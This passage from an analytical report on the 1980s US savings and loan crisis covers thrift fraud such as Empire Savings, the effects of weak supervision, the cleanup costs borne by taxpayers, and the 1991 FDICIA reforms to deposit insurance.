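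States then competed to be more permissive. Many of California's largest thrifts switched to federal charters, and the assets of its state-chartered thrifts fell from $82 billion in 1980 to less than $30 billion in 1982. The state lost fees and cut its supervisory staff from 178 in 1978 to 44 in 1983. To win thrifts back, the legislature passed the Nolan bill, which from January 1983 let state-chartered thrifts put unlimited amounts into real estate. Texas and Florida had similarly permissive laws. The states collected fees from these thrifts, but the FSLIC would have to cover most of their deposits if they failed.

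### A loan that pays its own interest

In an example from the FDIC, a developer asks a thrift for $1 million for two years to build houses. The thrift charges a 4 percent fee, or $40,000, and 12 percent annual interest, or $240,000 over the two years. It adds both sums to the loan, which becomes $1.28 million, and pays itself out of the proceeds instead of collecting the money from the developer.

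The thrift reports the $40,000 fee as income immediately and about $120,000 of interest in each of the two years. The developer has paid nothing, and all of this reported income came from the thrift's depositors. The developer cannot miss a payment, because the thrift has already set aside the money for every payment. An examiner who checks the loan after 18 months finds it up to date, even if construction has not started.

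The fee also supplied the capital that the thrift had to hold against the loan. At the 3 percent minimum, a $1.28 million loan funded by deposits required about $38,400 of capital, and the $40,000 fee covered that, before tax, on the day the thrift made the loan. On paper, a thrift could therefore grow indefinitely without new capital from its owners.

If the developer has no buyers when the loan falls due, the thrift can delay a default by making a new loan on the same terms, large enough to repay the $1.28 million and cover another two years' interest and fee. The developer then owes about $1.64 million on a project that needed $1 million. The thrift can also hide losses on old loans with the fees from many new ones. Among the fastest-growing thrifts, loan fees accounted for nearly all net income in 1983 and 1984.

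Many of these loans were nonrecourse, meaning the developer gave no personal guarantee. If the houses sold well, the developer kept the profit, and if they didn't, the thrift got the site. A developer with no money in the project could leave the losses to the thrift, just as the thrift's owner could leave losses to the FSLIC.

Interest reserves have a legitimate use. A building produces no rent until it is finished, so a lender has to allow for interest during construction. The loan is reasonable if the developer has money at stake, the appraisal is honest, and the lender releases the money as the work is done. Some thrifts instead handed over the entire amount at the start and never checked the site.

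### Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas

Empire's assets grew from about $13 million in 1981 to more than $300 million two years later. It lent mostly to condominium developers along a stretch of Interstate 30 east of Dallas. This report earlier cited the land sales that inflated Empire's collateral as evidence of looting. The case also shows how much supervisors knew, and when.

*Fast Money and Fraud* (Pusey, 1989) reconstructed the scheme from court and property records. Danny Faulkner, a former house painter turned developer, ran the land sales with his partner James Toler. The final buyers were investors who put in no money of their own. Empire lent them about 110 percent of the cost, and they received up to $43,000 in cash for signing.

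On October 6, 1982, the day before federal examiners arrived, Empire's property subsidiary bought 82 acres at 52 cents per square foot and sold them to Faulkner and Toler at 85 cents. Faulkner and Toler sold 18.6 of those acres to an associate, who sold them to investors in seven plots at $6.95 per square foot, more than 13 times what Empire's subsidiary had paid. Faulkner's group made about $3.74 million that day and still owned the other 63.4 acres, free of debt.

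| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1982 | Spencer Blain arrives to run Empire. He soon buys control with money borrowed from Faulkner and Toler. |
| September 1982 | Empire's loans have more than quadrupled since December, and its deposits have tripled. |
| October to December 1982 | Bank Board examiners inspect Empire. |
| January 14, 1983 | The Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock sends Blain a letter listing the examiners' complaints. He ignores it and two more. |
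| April 1983 | Blain replies that Empire has done nothing wrong. By now he has lent at least another $200 million for condominiums. |
| May 1983 | The Texas state regulator forbids further land loans in the corridor. |
| September 1983 | Many of the loans come due, and investors can't pay. |
| March 14, 1984 | The Bank Board closes Empire. |

The examiners who reviewed Empire did their job well, although the region had only 116 examiners for 510 thrifts. They called Empire's concentration on one strip of condominiums "risky," objected to the brokered deposits, and reported that many borrowers owed more than the legal limit. They also found loan files without appraisals and construction money paid out without proper controls. Better-trained examiners would have made little difference unless somebody had acted on their findings.

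That task fell to the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock. Blain was one of its directors from 1979 to 1982 and chaired its executive committee while examiners were going through Empire's files. Pusey does not show that anyone there protected him. Still, the bank responded to a report of widespread violations by sending three letters to Blain, who had recently been a director, and he did not reply until April.

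The FSLIC paid out $279 million. Empire reported $309 million in assets in January 1984. Even if deposits had funded all of them, its flat-rate premium would have been about $257,000 a year, so the payout equaled more than a thousand years of premiums. Blain settled a civil racketeering suit for $100 million. The ABA Journal's *March 14, 1984* reports that about 120 participants were convicted, and the Dallas Observer's *Crime Pays* reports that Faulkner was sentenced to 20 years in prison.

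### A district that lost its supervisors

A chance event in the same region gives better evidence than one fraud of how much supervision mattered in general. In September 1983 the Little Rock bank moved to Dallas, mainly for the airport, and 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned instead of moving. Only two of the 11 who stayed with the bank were field agents, and they divided five states between them. The number of examinations also fell and did not recover until 1986.

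Kandrac and Schlusche used the move to separate the effect of supervision from that of regulation. They looked only at federally chartered thrifts, which had the same powers and capital rules everywhere, and compared the change in risk in the Dallas district with the change in other districts. They measured risk as the share of assets in commercial property loans, land and construction loans, and investments in service corporations, subsidiaries that thrifts used for ventures such as property development.

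Before the move, the share of thrifts' assets in these categories had followed a similar path in the Dallas district and elsewhere. Afterwards, it rose by about 5 percentage points more in the Dallas district than elsewhere, or about 3.5 points more after adjusting for local economic conditions and differences between thrifts. That is a large change for thrifts that started with about 7.5 percent of their assets in these categories and had very little capital. By the end of 1985, the gap was more than 7 points.

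Kandrac and Schlusche tested whether the oil-driven property boom in Texas and Louisiana, both in the district, could explain the gap. The gap remained when they compared Arkansas with neighboring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil, and when they compared the district with other oil-producing states. Thrifts in Texas did not increase their risk more than thrifts in the rest of the district. Most convincingly, similar commercial banks in the district, which faced the same economy under different supervisors, showed no such increase in risk.

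In early 1986 ten other districts lent 250 staff for six weeks of examinations, and the extra risk-taking stopped. This fits the explanation that weak supervision had allowed it, but oil prices collapsed the same year, so thrifts may have wanted to make fewer new property loans anyway.

Failures in the district also cost more than failures elsewhere, by about 48 percentage points of the failed thrifts' assets, or about 30 points after adjustments. Failed thrifts there were about three times as likely to have been below the 3 percent capital minimum a year before failure. Too few thrifts had failed before the move for a full before-and-after comparison, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence on lending. It still suggests that the lack of supervisors mattered both when thrifts chose their loans and when failing thrifts needed to be closed. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision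 and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche 2021), adds that thrifts in the district also grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital.

### What bad thrifts cost sound ones

To keep its insured savers, a sound institution has to match the rates that reckless thrifts in the same market pay. In Texas, where insolvent thrifts were most common, even well-capitalized banks and thrifts had to pay about half a percentage point more than institutions elsewhere, and sometimes more. Bankers called this the Texas premium.

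For the invented thrift with $95 million of deposits, half a percentage point of extra interest is $475,000 a year, or six times what it paid for deposit insurance in 1984. The FSLIC's failure to close other thrifts therefore cost a cautious owner in Texas much more than the insurance did. Higher interest costs also pushed sound thrifts toward loans with higher returns, since a home mortgage might no longer earn enough to cover what they paid savers.

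The premium peaked in mid-1987 and fell as regulators merged insolvent thrifts and replaced their most expensive deposits. By the end of 1989 the average cost of deposits at Texas banks was only 0.08 points above the rest of the country. The timing supports the view that insolvent thrifts had been pushing rates up. A separate study by Brewer and Mondschean also supports it, finding that weaker thrifts paid more even on fully insured deposits, which carried no risk for savers.

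The evidence on lending standards is less clear. Bank regulators recalled that developers played banks and thrifts off against each other, and that banks began to copy the thrifts by lending developers the money for fees and interest and asking them to put in less of their own. Hugh McColl, who ran the bank NCNB, complained that a neighbor's bad lending could produce enough empty space to "crush even your wisest decision."

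But banks had their own reasons to move into property. They were losing large corporate borrowers to the bond and commercial paper markets, and the 1982 law had removed statutory limits on national banks' real estate loans. The FDIC concludes that the banking crises of the 1980s would have happened without the thrifts. The Dallas results are also evidence against a strong effect of thrifts on banks, at least up to mid-1985. If reckless thrifts had led their competitors to take more property risk, the matched commercial banks in that district should have done so too.

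### Pressure from Congress

Edwin Gray, the Bank Board's chairman from 1983 to 1987, had supported deregulation, but Empire helped change his mind. After it failed, the Bank Board barred undercapitalized thrifts from growing by more than the interest they credited to existing deposits, and required the others to get permission to grow by more than 25 percent a year. The industry's asset growth fell from nearly 20 percent in 1984 to less than 10 percent in 1985. In 1985 the Bank Board also required thrifts to get permission for direct investments above 10 percent of assets, and it moved its examiners to the regional banks, where the budget office could not restrict their pay.

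The industry, the administration and important members of Congress fought these efforts. Thrift owners and developers had told some of the members that regulators were "Gestapo-like." In 1986 Jim Wright of Texas, soon to be Speaker of the House, asked Gray to take up the case of Craig Hall, a developer in trouble with a thrift's government-appointed conservator. The Texas Observer (1987) reports that Gray eventually ordered a new conservator to adjust Hall's loans. Wright said this had saved several thrifts and prevented a panic. He may have been right about Hall, since foreclosing on a large borrower can cost a lender more than easing the terms. But others with complaints about regulators then came to Wright for help.

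The best-known case is Lincoln Savings, a California thrift controlled by Charles Keating. To head off tighter rules, Keating enlisted politicians and the economist Alan Greenspan, according to the ABA Journal (July 8, 1993). On April 2, 1987, Senators Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn and John McCain met Edwin Gray, the Bank Board's chairman, to discuss its treatment of Lincoln. A week later those four and Senator Donald Riegle met the San Francisco officials who were examining Lincoln. All five had received political contributions from Keating or his associates. In 1991 the Senate Ethics Committee reprimanded Cranston and criticized the other four less severely.

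Lincoln stayed open until April 1989. The senators may not have caused the two-year delay, because by 1987 the FSLIC was insolvent and was leaving hundreds of other thrifts open even though no one had intervened for them. But the meetings were still a warning to examiners elsewhere about what could happen if they pursued a well-connected owner.

### Was deregulation the cause?

Pusey blamed deregulation for giving dishonest managers "the motive, the opportunity and the means." But in March 1989, after reviewing 26 failed thrifts, the GAO told Congress that the root cause was white-collar crime, ahead of deregulation or a weak economy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White-Collar Crime to Blame for Crisis, GAO Tells House Panel* (1989). The risks that thrifts took had different legal origins, though both claims treat deregulation as a single event.

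| Risk | What made it legally possible |
|---|---|
| Long fixed-rate mortgages funded by short-term deposits | Thrifts' traditional powers |
| Federal thrifts' construction loans for the full appraised value | The laws of 1980 and 1982 |
| Unlimited property investment by California's state-chartered thrifts | The Nolan bill, from 1983 |
| Empire's condominium lending | Texas rules dating from the late 1970s |
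| Very fast growth on insured, brokered deposits | Higher coverage and looser interest ceilings from 1980, with no federal growth limit until after Empire failed |
| Reporting lent fees as income | The Bank Board's accounting rules |
| False appraisals, loans above the legal limit, secret payments to insiders | Nothing: these were already violations |

By Pusey's dates, Empire's loans had already quadrupled before President Reagan signed the 1982 law on October 15, and Empire did not need the law because it was a state-chartered thrift. Empire is still often presented as a product of that law, and the ABA Journal says Blain began his lending spree almost immediately after Congress passed it. Pusey's dates are more detailed and fit the examiners' arrival in October. The 1980 law did help Empire, because Empire's growth depended on brokers who could place fully insured deposits of up to $100,000.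 When Empire failed, large certificates of deposit made up more than 90 percent of its liabilities.

Most of what Empire did with the money was already forbidden, and a regulator could have stopped it by limiting growth and enforcing existing rules. Other losses did depend on thrifts' new lending powers. In 1984, a federal thrift could honestly lend the full appraised value of an office block, and lose the money when rents fell, without breaking any rule.

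The Dallas evidence shows that the new powers did more damage where supervision was weak. Every federal thrift in the comparison had those powers, so the evidence can't show what weak supervision would have done without them. But few thrifts failed before 1980, even though the Bank Board had separated examination from enforcement since the 1930s. While the law confined thrifts mostly to home loans and regulators capped deposit rates, poor supervision left thrifts exposed to changes in interest rates but gave reckless owners little opportunity for risky growth.

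New investment powers were also not enough on their own to make a thrift reckless. Texas thrifts had been free to invest in property development since the late 1970s, but Empire was still a small home lender when Blain took it over in 1982.

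## What the cleanup cost and who paid

Cleaning up the 1,043 thrifts that failed between 1986 and 1995 cost about $152.9 billion, and taxpayers paid 81 percent of it. Curry and Shibut (2000) calculated these figures for the FDIC in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, using data as of the end of 1999, when the government had sold nearly all of the failed thrifts' assets.

### The final account

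The FSLIC handled 296 of the failures, with $125 billion in assets, before Congress abolished it in August 1989. The Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) handled the other 747, with $394 billion.

| $ billion | Thrift industry | Taxpayers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSLIC failures | 22.0 | 41.0 | 63.0 |
| RTC failures | 7.1 | 75.6 | 82.7 |
| Tax breaks for buyers of failed thrifts | 0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
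| Extra interest on special bonds | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 29.1 | 123.8 | 152.9 |

(Rounding explains the small gaps between the rows and the totals.)

The tax breaks should be counted in the cleanup's cost because the FSLIC used them in place of cash. A buyer paid no tax on the help it received and could sometimes use the failed thrift's losses to reduce its own taxes, so it asked the FSLIC for less money.

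The industry's share included $6.1 billion that the FSLIC had in reserve at the end of 1985 and $5.8 billion in premiums from 1986 to 1989. At the old rate of 8.3 cents per $100, premiums on the $900 billion of deposits that the FSLIC insured in 1987 would have been about $750 million a year, so the total cost of the cleanup equaled roughly 200 years of premiums.

Banks also paid part of the cost listed under thrifts in the table. The thrift industry's share includes $8.2 billion that a special corporation raised for the FSLIC by selling bonds from 1987. Thrifts paid the interest at first, but a 1996 law spread future payments across all FDIC-insured institutions.

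The count starts in 1986 because the FSLIC became insolvent that year. The FDIC's annual estimates for failures from 1980 to 1985 add up to another $12.3 billion. The table may already include some of this, because the FSLIC may have paid it after 1985.

The FSLIC's failures cost about 50 cents per dollar of assets, and the RTC's cost 21 cents. The FSLIC resolved 185 of its 296 thrifts in 1988, when Texas accounted for a large share of failures, while the RTC sold many of its assets after property markets had begun to recover. The RTC's lower cost therefore doesn't show that it did a better job.

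### How the Resolution Trust Corporation worked

Congress created the RTC in 1989 as a temporary agency to take over failed thrifts, pay their insured depositors and sell their assets. The RTC ran each thrift under government control while shrinking it, then usually transferred the deposits to a healthy institution, along with the money to back them, and sold the remaining assets.

According to the GAO's *Resolution Trust Corporation's 1995 and 1994 Financial Statements* (1996), the RTC's thrifts owed $277 billion when it resolved them, including $221 billion to depositors, and it protected 25 million accounts. The GAO put the RTC's total cost at $87.9 billion, so the thrifts' assets covered roughly two-thirds of what they owed. The RTC also recovered about $2.4 billion from professional liability claims, but only $26 million in criminal restitution.

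The RTC could borrow working capital and repay it as it sold assets, but it needed money from Congress for the losses that sales would never cover. Congress provided $50 billion in 1989, $30 billion in March 1991, and $25 billion in December 1991. The RTC could use the last $25 billion only until April 1, 1992. It had used $6.7 billion by then, and it waited more than 20 months for Congress to release the rest.

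These funding gaps slowed the cleanup. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) testified in 1991 that the RTC had closed only 22 thrifts from January to March of that year as its loss funds ran low, compared with 155 in its busiest quarter of 1990. The RTC took control of 59 thrifts in 1992 and only 9 in 1993, though fewer thrifts were failing by then. Congress had created the RTC to end delays in closing insolvent thrifts, but funding the agency in installments caused new delays.

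About $30 billion of the first $50 billion came from bonds issued by another special corporation, which Congress presented as a public-private partnership. The industry covered the principal by spending $2.4 billion on government securities that would grow to $30 billion by the time the bonds came due. The Treasury paid most of the interest for 30 or 40 years. Curry and Shibut valued these payments as of the time of borrowing and found that taxpayers had provided $24.2 billion of the $30.1 billion. The bonds had a slightly higher interest rate than ordinary Treasury debt, which accounts for the extra $1 billion in the table.

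### Why the GAO's total is higher

The GAO put the cost of the cleanup at $160.1 billion, including $132.1 billion from taxpayers. Its figures are as of the end of 1995, four years earlier than Curry and Shibut's.

| $ billion | GAO, end of 1995 | Curry and Shibut, end of 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| RTC failures | 87.9 | 82.7 |
| FSLIC failures | 64.7 | 63.0 |
| Tax breaks | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Extra interest on special bonds | not counted | 1.0 |
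| Total | 160.1 | 152.9 |

Most of the difference comes from the RTC. In 1995 it still had about $8 billion of assets to sell, and the GAO's figure included $6.6 billion of expected future losses and expenses. The RTC had deliberately valued assets cautiously, and they sold for more than it expected as the economy improved. The later figure is therefore better, though the two differ by less than 5 percent.

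### Whether to count the interest

Some published estimates reached $500 billion, mainly because they included decades of interest on the money borrowed for the cleanup. The GAO expected $111.8 billion of interest on the special bonds and another $209 billion over 30 years if the government had borrowed all the money Congress appropriated. Adding both to $160.1 billion gives $481 billion.

Curry and Shibut reject adding interest on the borrowed money to the cost of the cleanup. They compare the cleanup to a $100,000 house bought with a 30-year loan at 10 percent. The buyer eventually pays about $316,000, but the house still costs $100,000, because money due in 30 years is worth much less than money today. The GAO agreed that including interest would overstate the economic cost.

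The argument holds for the GAO's own numbers. At 7 percent, interest on the $99.3 billion in appropriations is $6.95 billion a year. Discounted at 7 percent, 30 years of that interest is worth $86.3 billion and the final repayment of $99.3 billion is worth $13.0 billion, which add up to the $99.3 billion borrowed.

Correcting for inflation removes much of the apparent cost, even without discounting at the government's borrowing rate. With inflation of 3 percent a year, the $308 billion in payments would be worth about $177 billion in dollars from the time of borrowing.

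The $481 billion figure also double-counts the interest that taxpayers would pay on the special 1989 bonds. The $160.1 billion already includes the present value of that interest, $25.3 billion, and the sum then adds the same interest again at face value.

Curry and Shibut, however, don't consistently apply their own principle that a dollar paid later is worth less. By that principle, a dollar spent in 1987 cost more than one spent in 1995, but their total adds most of the spending at face value. At 7 percent a year, $1 billion at the start of 1987 equals about $1.7 billion at the start of 1995. Stating the whole bill in 1995 values would raise it above $152.9 billion, but it would still be far below $500 billion.

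The GAO estimated that $176 billion of the $209 billion in interest would come due after 1995, so much of the burden fell on people who were not yet paying taxes when the thrifts failed.

### Forecasts that trebled and then fell

In August 1989 the government expected the RTC's work to cost $50 billion. Brumbaugh (1989) had already argued that the administration's projections were too low.

| Date | Forecaster | Estimate | Coverage |
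|---|---|---|---|
| August 1989 | Treasury and RTC | $50 billion | RTC failures |
| June 1991 | Treasury and RTC | $100 billion to $160 billion | RTC failures |
| June 1992 | CBO | about $215 billion, in 1990 dollars | the whole crisis |
| Final year of the cleanup | Treasury | $120 billion | RTC failures |
| Outcome | | $82.7 billion | RTC failures |
| Outcome | | $152.9 billion | all failures from 1986 |

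The estimates rose partly because the government had underestimated how many thrifts would fail. It first expected the RTC to receive a little over 400 thrifts with $200 billion in assets. Less than a year later it expected 700 or 800 with more than $400 billion. Each failure also cost more than expected because forecasters had relied on thrifts' own reports, which were often out of date and reflected the lenient accounting rules. The losses became clear only when officials went through the assets. William Seidman, who ran the RTC, later wrote that within three months the problem looked "far worse than anyone in government had envisioned."

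Other forecasts were even higher. The Los Angeles Times' *S&L Bailout Short by $68 Billion; Slow U.S. Action Blamed* (1990) reported that the GAO had raised its estimate in five months from $257 billion to $325 billion, which most likely included interest. In September 1991, the CBO's director predicted a cost of more than $190 billion and the closure of 1,500 institutions (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The following June, CBO (1992) still expected a final bill of about $215 billion.

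These later forecasts proved too high because regulators assumed that bad conditions would last. Instead, interest rates fell and the economy improved, so fewer thrifts failed than expected and their assets sold for more. Earlier forecasts, made while regulators were still finding losses, had been too low. Both errors mattered because Congress used the forecasts to decide how much money to provide.

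### The goodwill lawsuits

The totals leave out a debt from the mergers of the early 1980s. When Congress stopped letting buyers count supervisory goodwill as capital in 1989, many suddenly had too little capital. Regulators closed some, and others had to shrink.

On July 1, 1996, in *United States v. Winstar Corp.*, the Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts with three such buyers and owed them damages. The Court left the amount to lower courts. The CBO had already added $9 billion to its projections of federal spending for 1997 to 2002 to cover possible claims.

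Curry and Shibut report that 141 buyers had sued by July 31, 2000. Judgments and settlements came to $1.16 billion, including a single $909 million award to Glendale Federal Bank. Most of this was not yet final because four of the six unpaid judgments were on appeal. Another 103 cases had not gone to trial. The known awards would add less than 1 percent to the $152.9 billion cleanup cost, and the CBO's $9 billion figure would add about 6 percent.

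Curry and Shibut exclude the lawsuits because the claims came from a change in the law, not from the failures. The GAO listed them as a direct cost of the crisis but left the amount blank. The GAO's treatment seems better, because the goodwill had replaced cash from the FSLIC and the damages were partly a late payment for those mergers.

### How much of the bill came from waiting

The final bill is most often compared with the $25 billion that closing the insolvent thrifts would have cost in early 1983, but the two figures cover different thrifts. The 1993 national commission's $25 billion was for the 415 thrifts with negative tangible capital at the end of 1982. The final bill covers 1,043 failures, including many thrifts that were solvent by that measure in 1982. The difference between the figures, five-sixths of the final bill, is therefore not a reliable measure of what delay cost.

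The commission's $25 billion figure also depends on the simple assumption that the insolvent thrifts owed 10 percent more than their tangible assets were worth. The whole industry, including its healthy members, had estimated capital of minus 12 percent at market value in 1982, so the gap at the worst thrifts was probably wider. If it was 20 percent, closing them would have cost about $50 billion. Timing matters too, because $25 billion borrowed in early 1983 at 8 percent would have grown to about $43 billion by early 1990.

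Philip Bartholomew made a closer comparison in a 1991 CBO staff memorandum, which looked at the same thrifts under both early and late closure. American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says* reports that Representative Henry Gonzalez, chairman of the House Banking Committee, had asked for the memorandum because regulators were considering another round of leniency.

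The study covered 1,130 thrifts that regulators had resolved between 1980 and 1990 or expected to resolve in 1991. On average they had been insolvent by tangible capital for 38 months, and their estimated cost was $127 billion in 1990 dollars. Bartholomew then estimated what they would have cost if regulators had acted when each first became insolvent on this measure. Because the books would have shown a shortfall close to zero at that date, he used a statistical model to estimate the market value of each thrift's assets and debts, including losses not yet recorded, and added the government's administrative expenses. This gave $61 billion, so he attributed the other $66 billion, or 52 percent of the total, to delay.

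*Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker defending the study, describes this method. It was a reply to Brian Olasov, who had complained that the study accepted book values without question. If the letter's account is right, Olasov was mistaken on that point.

Kane and Yu raised a different objection, that studying only failed thrifts leaves out the ones that waiting saved. The CBO had already examined this, using about 345 thrifts that had been insolvent at some time in the 1980s but were solvent again in 1991. It expected 70 percent of them to fail eventually, and allowing for the survivors reduced its estimate of the cost of delay by only $1.5 billion. Its failure forecasts at that time were too pessimistic, so the correction should probably be larger. But even if all 345 had survived, a proportional correction would have been only about $5 billion.

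The comparison involves three other assumptions:

- **Prices.** The $127 billion includes forecasts made when officials were overestimating the cost of the cleanup. Lower final costs would reduce the estimated cost of delay. On the other hand, selling so many thrifts earlier might have pushed prices down, which would have made prompt closure more expensive.
- **Interest.** Putting both sums in 1990 dollars removes inflation, but the government would have had to spend the $61 billion sooner. At an interest rate 4 percentage points above inflation, 38 months adds about $8 billion. The cost of delay would then be $58 billion, or 46 percent of the total.
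- **Later shocks.** The estimate credits early closure with avoiding losses from the oil and property slumps. But a Texas land loan made before the closure would still have lost value afterwards. If a private investor had bought it, the taxpayer would have avoided the loss, but somebody would still have borne it.

The CBO's estimate is also biased in the other direction, because it counts delay only from when a thrift ran out of tangible capital. Many thrifts were deeply insolvent at market value before then, and some of the $61 billion came from that earlier delay.

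DeGennaro and Thomson used a different method and an earlier starting date, and they also found that closing thrifts late cost significantly more than closing them promptly would have. Kane and Yu put the difference in that study at $6 billion to $12 billion, roughly 30 to 60 percent of the $20.3 billion, in 1980 values, that late closure cost. About half the cost therefore seems a reasonable estimate of what delay added, though neither study supports a precise figure. Much of this loss arose after thrifts had run out of capital, when it was too late for a risk-based premium to deter their owners.

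Lawrence White, an economist who had served on the Bank Board, believed that most of the FSLIC's losses were already unavoidable by 1986. If he was right, delay was most expensive before then. Kane and Yu's figures partly support him. Using the FSLIC's actual costs per dollar of assets, they estimate that resolving every thrift that was insolvent at market value would have cost $96 billion in 1985 and $132 billion in 1988. Most of the 1988 cost was already there in 1985, but the $36 billion increase over three years was still large.

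### Money moved and money wasted

The cleanup's cost to taxpayers differs from its cost to the country. When the government pays a depositor $10,000, it moves money from taxpayers to someone who would otherwise have lost that amount. Any real waste happened earlier, when the thrift spent the deposit badly.

Suppose a thrift lends a developer $10 million. The developer pays $2 million for land, spends $7 million on an office building and keeps $1 million. The project fails, and the insurer sells the land for $1 million and the building for $3 million.

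| $ million | Paid | Later value | Loss | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 2 | 1 | 1 | to the previous landowner |
| Building | 7 | 3 | 4 | labor and materials wasted |
| Developer's share | 1 | 0 | 1 | to the developer |
| Total | 10 | 4 | 6 | |

The insurer loses $6 million, but only $4 million of that is waste. The landowner and the developer gained the other $2 million.

The interest-rate losses of the first phase were mostly transfers too. A homeowner who kept a $100,000 mortgage at 8 percent when new loans cost 10 percent saved about $2,000 a year at the thrift's expense, and the house was just as useful as before. The property lending of the second phase wasted much more, because builders used labor and materials on offices that stood empty.

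Kane and Yu think that closing insolvent thrifts promptly would have restrained this construction and left the country with more valuable property. They describe "see-through buildings" that were still holding back job growth in many areas in 1994. They also argue that delay encouraged households to spend too much, because savers could count their insured deposits as wealth before anyone had budgeted for the taxes needed to cover them.

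Neither they nor Curry and Shibut estimate the waste in dollars. The waste could be well below $152.9 billion, because that total includes so many transfers. But the total leaves out some real losses, such as empty buildings financed by lenders that survived.

The cleanup total may also leave out higher interest on the government's other borrowing. Shoven, Smart and Waldfogel (1991) suggest in *Real Interest Rates and the Savings and Loan Crisis* that insolvent thrifts pushed up the interest the Treasury had to pay by competing with it for savers' money. They call their evidence preliminary, and tight monetary policy and budget deficits were also raising rates. Still, an extra tenth of a percentage point on each $1 trillion of federal debt costs taxpayers $1 billion a year, most of which goes to bondholders.

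## What the 1991 reforms repaired and what they left

At the end of 1991 the fund that insured bank deposits was $7 billion in deficit, and members of Congress feared that banks would repeat the thrift crisis. That December, Congress passed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act (FDICIA). The act set rules for when regulators must close a failing institution, required the FDIC to charge riskier institutions more for insurance, and limited whom the FDIC could protect when an institution failed.

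### Closing banks by rule

Congress answered the forbearance of the 1980s with prompt corrective action, which ties supervisory steps to a bank's capital. These are the bands that regulators set in 1992:

| Band | Total / Tier 1 / leverage ratio | What the law compels |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | At least 10% / 6% / 5% | No dividend that would leave the bank undercapitalized (this applies to every band) |
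| Adequately capitalized | At least 8% / 4% / 4% | No brokered deposits without the FDIC's permission |
| Undercapitalized | Below any of those minimums | A plan to restore capital, with a limited guarantee from any parent company; limits on growth; prior approval for acquisitions, branches and new lines of business; no brokered deposits |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6%, 3% or 3% | At least one harsher step, such as a forced share sale or merger, a cap on deposit interest, or new managers; no bonuses or raises for senior officers without approval |
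| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | A receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless the regulator and the FDIC agree on a better course |

Tier 1 capital is mostly shareholders' equity, and total capital adds items such as some long-term debt. The Tier 1 and total capital ratios compare each measure with assets weighted for risk, so a Treasury bond has a weight of zero and a business loan counts in full. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with unweighted assets. Regulators have since raised the Tier 1 thresholds and added a test for common equity.

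The regulator and the FDIC can delay closing a critically undercapitalized bank, but they must review that decision every 90 days. After about a year, only a solvent, recovering bank can stay open. FDICIA also required annual examinations for most banks and accounting at least as strict as the ordinary standards, which ruled out the Bank Board's methods of creating capital on paper.

Under these rules, the hypothetical thrift with $5 million of capital and losses of $1.85 million a year would have been undercapitalized within a year and reached the 2 percent line after about 20 months. In the 1980s it could have stayed open for years after that.

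The rule would still have saved the insurer little on that thrift's old mortgages, because it relies on book capital, which remained at 5 percent after the mortgages had lost $16 million of market value.

### Charging by risk

FDICIA also ended the flat premium. From 1993 the FDIC sorted banks into nine groups, using three levels of capital and three levels of supervisory rating. Garnett and colleagues explain that the FDIC used supervisory ratings because examiners learned things about a bank that its published accounts did not show. It added capital ratios so that a weak bank could lower its premium by raising capital.

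The safest group of banks paid 23 cents per $100 of deposits and the riskiest paid 31 cents. The FDIC knew this range was too narrow to reflect the difference in risk, but it had to rebuild its fund, and most of the money had to come from sound banks because most banks were sound. It also feared that a steep charge would push weak banks into failure.

By 1996 the bank fund had reached its target of 1.25 percent of insured deposits, and the law then stopped the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks anything. For almost ten years more than 95 percent of institutions paid nothing, so most banks again faced a flat rate, whatever risks they took within the top group. Congress lifted the restriction in 2006.

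FDIC's *Historical Information on Assessment Rates* (2024) gives the schedules for established banks, in cents per $100:

| Period | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 to mid-1995 | 23 | 31 |
| 1996 to 2006 | 0 | 27 |
| 2007 to 2008 | 5 | 43 |
| April 2009 to March 2011 | 7 | 77.5 |
| April 2011 to June 2016 | 2.5 | 45 |
| July 2016 to 2022 | 1.5 | 40 |
| Since January 2023 | 2.5 | 42 |

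Since 2011 banks have paid premiums on their total assets minus tangible equity, not on their deposits. The FDIC first sets a rate of 5 to 32 cents. For small banks it uses a formula that combines financial data with supervisory ratings, and for large banks it uses a separate method. It then subtracts up to 5 cents for banks with unsecured debt, which absorbs losses before the fund does, and can add up to 10 cents for large banks that rely on brokered deposits.

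With $100 million of assets and $5 million of capital, the hypothetical thrift would now pay between $47,500 and $304,000 a year before adjustments, compared with about $79,000 in 1984. The highest starting rate is 27 cents per $100 above the lowest, which penalizes risk. But under Merton's option formula, raising asset volatility from 3 to 10 percent makes the guarantee worth $1.93 more per $100 to a thrift with that much capital. Even the full 27-cent increase would recover only about a seventh of that gain.

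*How Do Government Guarantees Affect Deposit Supply?* (Flanagan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a study by Duffie and colleagues (2003) that estimated fair premiums from the price of insuring banks' debt against default. In 2002 the fair premium was as high as 64 cents for some banks, while most banks were paying between 0 and 3 cents. These estimates come from market prices, so they include what investors charge for bearing losses that occur in bad times. An insurer that only wanted to cover its average losses would charge less.

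### Limiting whom the FDIC could protect

Before 1991 the FDIC often sold a failed bank with all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit. It could do this whenever the sale cost less than liquidating the bank and paying off insured depositors, even if a cheaper solution existed. Large depositors therefore had little reason to watch their bank. FDICIA required the FDIC to choose the method that costs the fund least, so uninsured depositors usually take a loss unless a buyer will pay enough to take their deposits too.

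Congress allowed an exception for failures that threaten the wider financial system. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board must recommend it, and the Treasury secretary must approve it after consulting the president. The FDIC then has to recover the resulting loss through a special charge on the industry.

Officials first invoked the exception in 2008, for Wachovia, but Wells Fargo bought that bank without government help. They used it again for Citigroup and for a temporary guarantee covering bank debt and business checking accounts across the industry. In 2010 Congress barred officials from using the exception to help an individual bank unless it was already in receivership.

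### The test of 2008 to 2013

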